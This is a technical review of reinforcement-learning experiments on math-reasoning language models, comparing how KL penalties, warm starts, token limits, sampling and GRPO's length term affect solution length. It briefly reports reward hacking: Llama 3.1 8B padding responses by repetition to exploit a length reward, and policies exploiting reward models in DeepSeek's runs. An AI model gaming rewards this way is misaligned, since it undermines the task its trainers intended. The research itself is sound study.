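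$$q(1-q)(a_L - a_S)$$

For the same difference in accuracy, the training signal favoring a style is 250 times weaker when the style's share of answers, *q*, is 0.001 than when it is 0.5. With a fixed learning rate, the time a useful style needs to become common is roughly inversely proportional to its starting share, so a style that starts at 1 percent would take about a tenth as long as one that starts at 0.1 percent.

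A low sampling temperature can make a rare style of response even rarer. Havrilla and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for PPO after a warm start and 0.2 without one. Suppose a response departs from the direct style at a single token, where the model assigns a probability of 0.999 to the direct continuation and 0.001 to the alternative. The alternative would then appear about once in 19,000 attempts at a temperature of 0.7, and about once in a million billion at 0.2. The researchers suggested that varying the temperature during training might have improved PPO's results.

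Nucleus sampling, which Shao and colleagues used, can remove rare options altogether. For example, it might keep only the most probable tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability. If the direct continuation alone has 99.9 percent, it removes every other token.

In the runs without SFT, Havrilla and colleagues still put two worked GSM8K solutions in the prompt, which gave the model examples of a short, direct style. These runs therefore do not show what the base models would have written without examples.

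Havrilla and colleagues also tried to make the solutions used in PPO training more varied by sampling extra responses and training only on those with the highest rewards. Most versions of this lowered accuracy. The answer check gives every correct solution the same reward, so selecting by reward does not favour unusual correct solutions over familiar ones.

They argued that a model could not explore the enormous number of possible texts at all without the habits it learned in pretraining to guide it. But they thought the same habits limited exploration early in training, and that further SFT made this worse.

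### What the KL penalty does to long solutions

In most of these runs, the reference model for the KL penalty was the one produced by the warm start. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that gives the best balance of reward and penalty, assuming that the policy can take any form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

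The probability of each response *y* to question *x* is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a β of 0.05, this factor is *e*²⁰, or about 485 million, times larger for correct responses than for wrong ones. This removes nearly all wrong responses unless correct ones were extremely rare under the reference model.

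But any two correct responses get the same factor, which cancels when we compare them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

With the penalty, a correct solution that was 1,000 times less likely than another before training remains 1,000 times less likely at the optimum. Removing the penalty would not create a preference for long solutions. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that without such a penalty, all distributions over correct responses are equally good.

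This makes it possible to estimate how common long solutions would become. The following calculation is again made here. At the optimum, where almost every response is correct, the odds of a long response against a short one are

$$\frac{q\,a_L}{(1-q)\,a_S}$$

The table assumes that one response in 1,000 is long before training.

| Accuracy of long responses | Accuracy of short responses | Long-to-short odds at the optimum | Share of long responses |
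|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0012 | 0.12% |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 2.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.0001 | 3 | 75% |

In the first row, the long style is clearly better, but its share barely rises from the original 0.1 percent. The short style also produces correct answers, so the optimum consists mostly of correct short responses. The long style becomes common only on questions where short solutions almost always fail.

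Training also seldom finds a correct answer to those questions. In the last row, 0.04 percent of responses are correct before training, so about one in 40 groups of 64 responses contains a correct answer. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the reference model can never succeed on a question, the optimum is the reference model itself.

### Limits of the calculation

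The calculation assumes that the policy can separate correct responses from wrong ones on every question. A real model usually cannot tell in advance which attempt will succeed. Suppose instead that it can change only how often it uses each style, while the accuracy of each style stays the same. The best odds are then

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{a_L-a_S}{\beta}\right)$$

In this version of the calculation, the result depends heavily on β. With accuracies of 0.6 and 0.5, the long style's share rises from 0.1 percent to 0.7 percent when β is 0.05, to 96 percent when β is 0.01, and to almost 100 percent when β is 0.001. By this calculation, the penalty could have blocked long solutions in ReFT's prose runs and in Havrilla and colleagues' PPO runs, but not in Qwen2.5-Math. Actual training probably falls between the two versions, since a model can both improve its solutions within a style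 and change styles.

DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04 is less restrictive than its closeness to 0.05 suggests, because its form of the penalty can take at most 0.04 off the weight of a token that has become more likely under the policy. Suppose half of a group is correct, so that correct responses have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. A style that is right 60 percent of the time then has an average advantage of +0.2. If the reward model's scores followed the correctness of the answers, the penalty would have slowed the growth of this style but not stopped it.

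The penalty also matters more when a solution departs from the reference model repeatedly. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that under GRPO, changes across many reasoning steps add up to a larger penalty than a change confined to the answer, though its rewards come from majority voting and not from an answer key. Length by itself adds no penalty, since once a check has begun, the reference model may give everything that follows the same probability as the policy does. But the reference model is unlikely to start the check. If it would do so once in 1,000 times and the policy always does, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9. At a β of 0.05, the penalty is 0.35, and three such decisions outweigh the reward for a correct answer. At a β of 0.001, even 100 of them add up to only 0.69.

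Luong and colleagues report that the divergence settled between 0 and 10 during ReFT's training on GSM8K programs. If that figure is a total for each solution, the training may have allowed one such change, which would add 6.9 to the divergence.

The policies in both ReFT and the Llama 2 runs with PPO collapsed without the penalty. Havrilla and colleagues attributed this to their unnatural training text, which mixed broken sentences with calculations in special tags. They thought the penalty would matter less for text closer to ordinary dialogue. If they were right, the penalty was needed partly because of the style of the worked solutions, and it also kept the policy close to that style.

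Both versions of the calculation also treat the reference model as fixed and each question as separate. DeepSeekMath's iterative version replaced the reference model between rounds, so any shift toward a long style in one round would have carried over into the next round's reference model. Training on some questions can also change how a model answers others. A model that learns to check its work on hard questions may start doing so on easy ones, and a direct style learned on easy questions may spread to hard ones.

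Finally, training may not reach the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained toy models that choose each token using only the previous token. Starting from eight random models, training made nearly all outputs valid, but it removed almost all their variety and moved them away from the ideal distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward itself pushes a policy towards a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. In the 2024 runs, such a collapse would most likely have favoured short solutions, because they were far more common at the start.

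### Questions that short solutions could solve

Checking a solution only helps if it would otherwise be wrong. If direct solutions are right 90 percent of the time, longer ones can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. ReFT's program run on GSM8K came close to this situation within about 40 of its 300 epochs. Like DeepSeekMath, ReFT reused its SFT questions, which probably made direct solutions succeed more often than they would have on new questions.

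After SFT, the Llama 2 7B model still failed 59 percent of the GSM8K test problems on its first attempt. It had many mistakes left to correct, so easy questions cannot fully explain the short answers in the Llama 2 runs. Longer solutions would have helped only if the model could recognise those mistakes.

Qwen2.5-Math was trained on harder questions than those in GSM8K, but its filter removed most of the questions where long solutions had the greatest advantage. The filter kept questions that SFT models solved in two to five of eight attempts. Assuming independent attempts, a question with a 50 percent success rate passes 82 percent of the time. In the second row of the table above, long responses are right 30 percent of the time and short ones 1 percent, but the overall success rate is only about 1 percent, so such a question passes about 0.3 percent of the time.

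Longer solutions could still have helped on the questions that remained after filtering. Direct solutions failed roughly 40 to 75 percent of the time, and a model that could find its own mistakes might have avoided many of those failures. The filter therefore reduced the incentive to try new approaches to very hard problems more than it reduced the incentive to check ordinary work.

The mix of questions also matters if a model tends to use one style for everything. Suppose long and short solutions are equally accurate on nine questions in ten, and on the tenth, long ones are right 30 percent of the time and short ones 1 percent. Averaged over all the questions, the long style gains only 2.9 percentage points. With a β of 0.05, the odds of using the long style at the optimum would be less than double the starting odds. With a β of 0.001, the same gain would be enough for the long style to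 take over, although it might do so very slowly because its starting share is so low.

### Settings by run and what each cause predicts

The table compares the main settings. The chance of a long response is again calculated assuming a style that appears once in 1,000 responses before temperature or nucleus sampling is applied.

| Setting | ReFT | Llama 2 with PPO | DeepSeekMath | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
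| Response limit during reinforcement learning | 700 tokens | Not listed | 1,024 tokens | Not reported; 4,096 in SFT |
| Starting point | 2 epochs of SFT on GSM8K | 2 or 4 epochs of SFT, or a prompt with two solutions | SFT on 776,000 examples | SFT on 2.5 million prose solutions, plus solutions using Python |
| Responses per question | Probably 1 per epoch | 4 | 64 | 32 |
| Chance of a long response in each group | 0.1% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
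| KL coefficient β | 0.05 for prose, 0.01 for programs | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Questions | Mostly word problems, reused from the warm start | GSM8K and SVAMP | 144,000 related to GSM8K and MATH, reused from SFT | 66,000 that SFT models solved in 2 to 5 of 8 attempts |

These causes can mask one another's effects. Raising the token limit may change nothing if the policy never samples a long response, and a better starting model may still write short solutions if the limit cuts off longer ones. An experiment that changes one setting and finds no effect therefore does not rule out that setting as a cause, unless the other settings already allow long responses.

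| Proposed cause | What we should see if it was important | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | Solutions grow until many are cut off, then grow further under a higher limit | Solutions stay far below the limit |
| Warm start on short solutions | Solutions grow when training starts from a base model or from a model that has imitated long solutions | Solutions stay short even when checking is common at the start |
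| KL penalty | Solutions grow when β falls from 0.05 to near zero, with much less change when it starts at 0.001 | Solutions grow just as much under a strong penalty |
| Easy questions | The same model writes longer solutions when it trains on harder questions | Solutions grow just as much on GSM8K |

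## What happens when similar models are trained without those settings?

When later researchers dropped the warm start, allowed longer responses and weakened the KL penalty, most models wrote longer solutions, including the base model behind DeepSeekMath. The evidence is strongest for the warm start, because two groups varied it while keeping the reinforcement learning the same. However, in a comparison of ten base models, the one behind Qwen2.5-Math gained the most accuracy even though its solutions hardly grew.

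### Qwen2.5-Math without a warm start

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, published their first results in a blog post on 25 January 2025. They took the 7B base model of Qwen2.5-Math, skipped SFT and trained it with PPO on about 8,000 MATH questions, sampling eight responses to each. A fixed rule checked the final answers, and there was no reward model. The model's context window of about 4,000 tokens limited the length of its solutions. The table shows the scores, and the average covers five benchmarks.

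| Model | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.4 | 5 of 30 | 30.2 |
| SFT on the same 8,000 questions | 54.6 | 1 of 30 | 26.5 |
| Finished Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 79.8 | 4 of 30 | 43.8 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 77.2 | 10 of 30 | 48.8 |

The average rose by 18.6 points, far more than in the 2024 runs that followed a warm start. One pass over the questions took 64,000 rollouts, compared with 2.1 million for the finished Qwen2.5-Math.

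Part of the gain reflects a prompt format that lowered the base model's score. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the same base model with the January run's prompt format and with the question alone. It solved 50.6 percent of MATH-500 with the format and 69.0 percent without it. The model from the January run scored 78.2 percent in their tests, which is 27.6 points above the first score but only 9.2 above the second.

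Zeng and colleagues reported that responses first became shorter, then steadily longer, and that the model began to reflect on its own work after a few training steps. They attributed the early drop in length to the base model's tendency to mix prose with program code, which training soon discouraged.

Yeo, Tong and colleagues cast doubt on this account in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They reran the training using the same setup with their own answer check and a limit of 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0 to 77.4 percent. Responses again shortened and then lengthened, but never became longer than the base model's, and words such as "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" became no more common. Solutions with and without code both got shorter early on, so a move away from code could not explain the drop in length.

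As the responses grew longer again, the policy's KL divergence from the base model fell. Yeo and colleagues therefore suspected that the KL penalty was pulling responses back towards their original length, in which case the growth was not a sign of a new way of reasoning.

The Hong Kong group's later work supports the rerun. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (March 2025), Zeng, Huang and colleagues trained the same base model again, with both PPO and GRPO. Accuracy improved, but responses that ended normally stayed about the same length. Average length changed mainly because the share of responses that hit the length limit changed. They suggested that the 4,000-token context was too small and that MATH was too easy for this model.

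### Ten base models, including DeepSeekMath's

*SimpleRL-Zoo* covers ten base models from four families. Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and trained each model on about 8,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH, chosen to match its ability. Weaker models trained on GSM8K and the easiest level of MATH, and most of the stronger ones trained on MATH levels 3 to 5. The next table shows accuracy in percent before and after training for seven of the models. The average covers six benchmarks.

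| Base model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.2 → 75.0 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 5.3 → 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 → 79.2 | 13.6 → 23.0 | 10.6 → 22.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 28.4 → 78.5 | 19.4 → 39.6 | 11.3 → 29.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 78.6 → 92.0 | 43.6 → 70.6 | 27.6 → 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.2 → 91.7 | 64.6 → 78.2 | 40.3 → 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 65.5 → 90.2 | 63.6 → 80.2 | 37.2 → 59.5 |
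| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.9 → 95.9 | 68.6 → 82.4 | 45.9 → 61.9 |

Responses grew longer in every model except Qwen2.5-Math 7B. DeepSeekMath's average response length across the benchmarks rose from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 within 80 training iterations, exceeding the 1,024-token limit of the 2024 run. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify DeepSeekMath's behaviour and found three to four times as many solutions that checked a result or worked through several cases.

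This is the most direct comparison available, because both DeepSeekMath runs began with the same pretrained model. But they differed in nearly everything else.

| Setting or result | 2024 run | 2025 run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | SFT on 776,000 examples | Base model |
| Reward | Reward model | Answer check |
| Response limit | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| KL coefficient β | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
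| Responses per question | 64 | 8 |
| Questions | About 144,000 | About 8,000 |
| GSM8K after training | 88.2% | 78.5% |
| MATH after training | 51.7% | 39.6% (MATH-500) |

The 2025 model wrote longer solutions but was less accurate than the 2024 model had been even before GRPO, when it scored 82.9 and 46.8 percent. The base model had already solved 36.2 percent of MATH in 2024, when Shao and colleagues put worked examples in its prompt, and the 2025 run ended only about 3 points higher. That run used far fewer questions, all of them easy, so more training might have closed the gap with the 2024 model.

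The new solutions also differed from typical long chains of thought. Words such as "wait" and "recheck" stayed rare in DeepSeekMath's responses throughout. Zeng and colleagues read the solutions and found less explicit checking, such as recalculating an intermediate result before using it. Yeo and colleagues relied on counting such words, which would miss this kind of checking.

Responses can also grow longer for bad reasons. Mistral 7B's responses often ran to the length limit and contained incoherent text in several languages. To detect this, Zeng and colleagues tracked the share of responses that the limit cut off and the average length of those that ended normally. For most models, the share cut off stayed below 5 percent while the average length of the others rose, so the growth was probably real.

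Mistral Small 24B changed the most. On olympiad problems, the share of its responses with checking or backtracking rose from almost zero to about half. Its pass@k on two competition benchmarks also stayed 13 to 30 points above the base model's for every *k* up to 128, unlike DeepSeekMath's in 2024. Yue and colleagues had seen base models overtake their trained versions at similar values of *k*, but mostly in Qwen2.5 models, whose base versions already checked their work fairly often. Mistral Small's gain may have lasted because the model had more to learn, or because its base version failed more often to finish with a readable answer.

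### Short solutions as a starting point

To test the warm start, Zeng and colleagues gave Mistral Small 24B 100 or 500 steps of supervised fine-tuning on about 15,000 short solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, then ran the same reinforcement learning on both versions and the base model. The fine-tuned versions started out more accurate, but the base model overtook them and reached longer responses. The more fine-tuning a version had received, the lower its best performance. In the 100-step version, checking, backtracking and working through cases all peaked at lower levels than in the base model. In the 500-step version, checking and working through cases became less common late in reinforcement learning.

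They repeated the test with OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction dataset. The table shows the best accuracy (in percent) reached within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning after different amounts of SFT. One pass through this dataset takes nearly 800 steps.

| SFT steps | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 36.6 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 93.0 | 69.4 | 32.3 | 48.2 |
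| 20 | 92.6 | 65.2 | 30.7 | 44.6 |
| 200 | 90.3 | 59.0 | 23.3 | 38.9 |
| 1,000 | 88.9 | 48.8 | 20.7 | 34.4 |
| 4,000 | 87.7 | 52.0 | 17.2 | 34.0 |

SFT lowered accuracy by at most 4.3 points on GSM8K, but by much more on harder problems. Researchers who tested mainly on GSM8K in 2024 could therefore easily have missed the harm from a warm start. This fits a 2022 finding by Uesato and colleagues that runs with and without SFT ended at similar accuracy on GSM8K.

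The result does not directly apply to DeepSeekMath or Qwen2.5-Math. Their SFT data consisted of good mathematical solutions, and this training raised DeepSeekMath's accuracy on MATH by more than 10 points. General instruction data may have weakened Mistral's mathematical ability. The fine-tuned models might also have caught up in longer runs.

Yeo and colleagues asked whether the problem was SFT itself or the short solutions. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on short, correct solutions to the MATH training questions, written by the finished 72B version of Qwen2.5-Math. They fine-tuned another on long, correct solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. Then they gave both copies the same reinforcement learning.

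After SFT on short solutions, accuracy on MATH-500 levelled off below 55 percent, and reinforcement learning barely changed it. After SFT on long solutions, accuracy exceeded 70 percent with enough data, and reinforcement learning could add more than 3 points. In both cases the reward favoured longer attempts when the answer was wrong, so even the model trained on short solutions was encouraged to write more. But the two sets of solutions came from different models and differed in more than length. QwQ, which wrote the long ones, may also have been better at mathematics.

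In a separate comparison, Yeo and colleagues found that a model did better after imitating QwQ's long solutions than after imitating artificially built ones. They built the artificial solutions by prompting models for one action at a time, such as breaking down the problem, solving a step or reflecting on it. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a model trained on these from 48.2 to 52.4 percent on MATH-500, but hardly improved its results on other benchmarks. It raised the scores of a model trained on QwQ's solutions from 54.1 to 59.4 percent on MATH-500 and from 21.8 to 25.2 percent on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions.

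SFT on long solutions also worked better than no SFT. When Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math's 7B base model, its average over four benchmarks was 41.0 percent with only reinforcement learning, 47.3 percent with only SFT on QwQ's solutions, and 49.7 percent with both. So a warm start does not in itself prevent long reasoning.

The Allen Institute's *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a training process that removed the reward model but kept the warm start. The models went through supervised fine-tuning, then learned from preferences between pairs of responses, and finally received reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The researchers called this last stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the name now in general use. The models outperformed other open models of their size, but that comparison measures the combined effect of all three stages.

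Results from 2024 had already given good reason to doubt that removing the reward model would be enough to produce long reasoning. ReFT and the default PPO runs of Havrilla and colleagues had no reward model, and neither produced long chains of thought. Yeo and colleagues also used checked answers to train a model that had been fine-tuned on short solutions, and it barely improved. This evidence suggests that the responses a model could produce at the start of training mattered more than whether a rule or a network scored them.

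### Token limits and rewards for length

The token limit matters once a model writes long solutions. Yeo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B, both fine-tuned on QwQ's solutions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Responses grew until they reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens. Many were then cut off before giving an answer, and training accuracy at times fell almost to zero. The share of cut-off responses eventually levelled off, probably because they received no reward and training therefore discouraged further growth.

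Liu and colleagues' tests show how much a low token limit can hurt a model that writes long solutions. They used a version of Qwen2.5-Math 7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long solutions from R1. It solved 88.1 percent of MATH-500 with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, but only 60.1 percent with about 3,000. The finished Qwen2.5-Math solved 83.6 percent with short solutions. They changed the limit only at test time, but a limit during training would have reduced rewards in much the same way. With the 2024 limits of 700 or 1,024 tokens, a model writing such long solutions would have received very little reward.

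Yeo and colleagues found that, with the same number of training samples, Llama 3.1 8B did better with a context window of 8,000 tokens than with one of 4,000 or 16,000. They concluded that a model needs more training to learn to use a larger window.

To control response length, the researchers designed a reward that depends on both correctness and length. In one version, the reward for a correct answer ranged from 2 for a very short response to 1 for one near the length limit. The reward for a wrong answer was −10 if the response was very short, about −5 at half the limit and almost 0 near it. A response that ran into the limit also received −10. This reward design made training more stable and improved accuracy on the test benchmarks. When the researchers instead gave longer correct answers a higher reward, response length increased sharply.

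The models eventually exploited the length reward too. On hard questions, Llama 3.1 8B began to lengthen its responses by repeating itself, and it made less use of "alternatively", a sign that it was trying another approach. A penalty for repeated phrases reduced this. Rewarding length alone in 2024 would therefore probably not have produced useful checking.

Yeo and colleagues also varied the discount on the correctness reward, which shrinks the reward for tokens far before the final answer. Without a discount, the model reached 57.8 percent on MATH-500. With a factor of 0.999 per token it reached 55.2 percent, and with 0.99 only 47.9 percent, below its 50.4 percent before reinforcement learning. At 0.99, a reward 500 tokens away shrinks to less than 1 percent of its full value. The model switched approaches more often under this strong discount, but it gave up on each one too quickly. A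 factor of 0.95, which ReFT's formulas imply if read literally, would have made long solutions nearly impossible to learn.

### The KL penalty, sampling and question difficulty

The evidence on the KL penalty is less direct, because none of these runs changed β alone. Open-Reasoner-Zero (Hu et al., 2025) removed the penalty and trained Qwen2.5's 32B base model with PPO and simple rule-based rewards. Accuracy and response length grew, so PPO itself was not what kept answers short in 2024. But this run also had no warm start, so the growth can't be attributed to removing the penalty alone.

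Responses can grow longer even under a strong penalty. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes a run that started without SFT and used GRPO with a β of 0.04, as in DeepSeekMath, and a limit of 700 tokens, as in ReFT. Responses grew longer during that run. The task was answering questions about images, where a response can grow a good deal and still fit within 700 tokens, but the result still fits the earlier estimate that DeepSeekMath's penalty would slow a shift towards longer solutions without stopping it.

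Sampling made a clearer difference. Zeng and colleagues varied the number of responses per question from 1 to 32 when training Mistral Small 24B. After 100 steps, average accuracy was about 6 points higher with 32 responses than with 8. With 1 or 4, training became unstable, and responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate. In a separate test of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, training at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2 generally worked better than training at 0.6 and 0.8. Havrilla and colleagues had used four responses per question and temperatures of 0.7 or lower with PPO, although PPO's value model makes it less dependent on having many responses per question.

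The effect of question difficulty depended on the model. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B's responses became shorter when it trained on easy questions and longer when it trained on hard ones. Mistral 7B learned from easy questions but collapsed on hard ones because it almost never earned a reward. DeepSeekMath's base model wrote longer responses even though it trained only on questions from GSM8K and the easiest level of MATH.

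These questions were not easy for DeepSeekMath's base model, which scored 28.4 percent on GSM8K. After supervised fine-tuning in 2024, it scored 82.9 percent, close to where Qwen2.5 7B started. That fine-tuning may therefore also have made the training questions easy, leaving less to gain from longer solutions.

Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5-Math on several question sets. With the Qwen prompt format, the easy questions in GSM8K gave the best result, almost doubling accuracy on much harder benchmarks. They argue that such training reinforces sound habits the model already has and adds no knowledge.

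### GRPO's length term

Liu and colleagues object that longer responses may be partly an artefact of GRPO's division by response length. They argue that this division favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

Suppose half the solutions in a group are correct, so that each correct solution has an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one −1. If an incorrect solution ends after 250 tokens, each token receives a weight of −0.004. If it continues to 1,000 tokens and is still wrong, each token receives −0.001. The penalty per token is four times larger for the shorter solution, so training makes the model more likely to ramble once a solution has gone wrong. When a solution is already right, ending sooner gives a larger reward per token, so training favours stopping over further checks.

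This bias arises once the outcome is mostly settled, not when the model chooses between a short and a long style at the start.

To remove the bias, Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It drops both the division by length and the division by the group's standard deviation:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\right], \qquad \hat A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

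In code, dividing the sum over tokens by a constant, such as the response length limit, makes every token count equally. The researchers also omitted the KL penalty. They argued that its main purpose is to keep the policy in the region where a reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary when training uses an answer check.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5's 1.5B base model on questions from MATH. Under both algorithms, responses grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On the test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was about the same. With a 3B Llama model given extra mathematical pretraining, GRPO again lengthened responses as accuracy rose, and Dr. GRPO largely prevented the lengthening.

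The bias therefore explains only some of the growth. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng and colleagues had also removed the division by each response's own length, and responses still grew in nine of ten models. Rambling alone also cannot explain changes in what the models wrote, such as the checking that began to appear in Mistral Small's responses.

Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math's 7B base model on MATH levels 3 to 5, which took 27 hours on eight A100 processors. With a test limit of about 3,000 tokens, the trained model averaged 51.4 percent over five benchmarks, compared with 45.1 percent for the finished Qwen2.5-Math. Most of the lead came from AIME 2024, where it solved 13 problems and the finished model solved 5. It scored lower on MATH-500, with 80.0 percent against 83.6.

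Such AIME results are unreliable. Zeng and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-Math 7B solved 12 of the 30 problems in a single run but averaged about 7 (24 percent) over 32 runs.

### Why the same term did not lengthen answers in 2024

DeepSeekMath's objective contained the same division by length, and Qwen2.5-Math also used GRPO. PPO's formula has no such term, but Liu and colleagues found that five popular open implementations of PPO divided by response length anyway, and that the practice predated GRPO. The five included the January replication's code and the software Yeo and colleagues used for their rerun. Responses in that rerun never became longer than the base model's, so dividing by length does not by itself guarantee longer responses.

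One reason is that the effect shortens correct answers as well as lengthening wrong ones. The advantages in a GRPO group always add up to zero, so both changes get the same total weight. Average length increases only if the wrong answers have more room to grow.

The warm start probably left these models with little rambling for training to reinforce. Base models often keep writing after they answer, which gives training many rambling responses to compare with shorter ones. A model fine-tuned on short solutions has already learned to stop once it states an answer. DeepSeekMath's token limit also capped wrong answers at 1,024 tokens, and its KL penalty discouraged changes in when the model stopped.

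DeepSeekMath's reward model may have weakened the effect further, because it could score a rambling response lower than a concise wrong one. But wrong answers could also have grown modestly longer without anyone noticing, because the results published in 2024 focused on accuracy.

Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ, but that division probably did not keep answers short. Bay and Yearick (2026) isolate its effect for rewards of 1 and 0 in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They prove that the size of the update on a question is proportional to σ under GRPO and to σ² under Dr. GRPO. In a group of eight responses, σ is 0.33 if one is correct and 0.5 if four are. The harder question therefore gets 66 percent as much weight as the easier one under GRPO and 44 percent under Dr. GRPO.

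Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 questions, each represented only by an adjustable chance of success, and found that GRPO improved on the hardest questions while Dr. GRPO stalled. The simulation involved no written solutions, so it did not directly measure effects on length. But long solutions have their greatest advantage on hard questions, and the division gives those questions more weight. If the division affected length in 2024, it probably made long solutions slightly easier to learn.

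Their analysis also shows why a model learns little from rare successes when groups are small. For a question that the model solves 5 percent of the time, a group of eight responses produces on average only 54 percent of the update that a very large group would. Reaching 95 percent of that update takes 69 responses, slightly more than the 64 used for DeepSeekMath.

### Reflection in base models

Liu and colleagues also object that reflection may not be a product of reinforcement learning. They gave 500 MATH questions to several base models, including DeepSeekMath 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero. They counted a response as reflective only if it contained a phrase such as "check again" and GPT-4o-mini also judged it to be reflective. Nearly all the base models produced such responses at least occasionally. In one response, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote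 that it was overthinking and would try again.

Reinforcement learning made reflection more common in R1-Zero and made responses much longer. The average correct response grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average wrong response grew from 1,039 to 8,206. Wrong answers may be longer partly because harder questions need more work.

Responses with reflection were not reliably more accurate. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This comparison cannot rule out that reflection helped during training by leading the model to correct solutions.

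Reinforcement learning can therefore build on some reflection already present in the base model, but the base models differed widely in how often they reflected and how much they gained.

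## Were the base models too small or too weak?

Size alone probably did not keep the 2024 models from learning to reason at length. DeepSeek reports that reinforcement learning failed on two small models but worked on another with 7 billion parameters, the same size as DeepSeekMath. Experiments with Qwen and Llama models of equal size suggest that pretraining matters more, especially whether it leaves a model with some tendency to check its work and abandon failed attempts. However, some later successes are less impressive than they look, because Qwen models also improve on popular benchmarks when their rewards are random.

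### DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek used GRPO to train both DeepSeekMath and R1-Zero, which were released eleven months apart. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, and there is more detail in the supplement to the version that *Nature* published in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each token.

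| Setting or result | DeepSeekMath | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 671 billion, of which 37 billion process each token |
| Starting point | SFT on 776,000 examples | Base model |
| Reward | Reward model | Fixed rules for correctness and format |
| Response limit | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Responses per question | 64 | 16 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.04 | 0.001 |
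| Training steps | Not stated | 10,400 |
| Response length | No growth reported | Grew steadily, from hundreds to thousands of tokens |
| MATH after training | 51.7% | 95.9% (MATH-500) |
| AIME 2024 | Not reported | 15.6% → 77.9% |

DeepSeek prompted R1-Zero to reason before answering and gave it a format reward for putting that reasoning between tags. DeepSeek avoided reward models because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human solutions, which often leave out reflection and checking, would limit exploration.

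R1-Zero succeeded despite sampling fewer responses than DeepSeekMath. It sampled 512 responses at each of its 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million in total, while a single pass over DeepSeekMath's questions produced 9.2 million. But R1-Zero's responses could be 32 times as long, and 64 times as long after DeepSeek doubled the limit at step 8,200. Accuracy and response length both jumped at that point. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

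DeepSeek also counted ten words associated with reflection, including "check", "mistake" and "however", and found that they appeared five to seven times as often. But reflection may not have taken up a larger share of each response, because Liu and colleagues had found that R1-Zero's responses were about eight times as long as its base model's.

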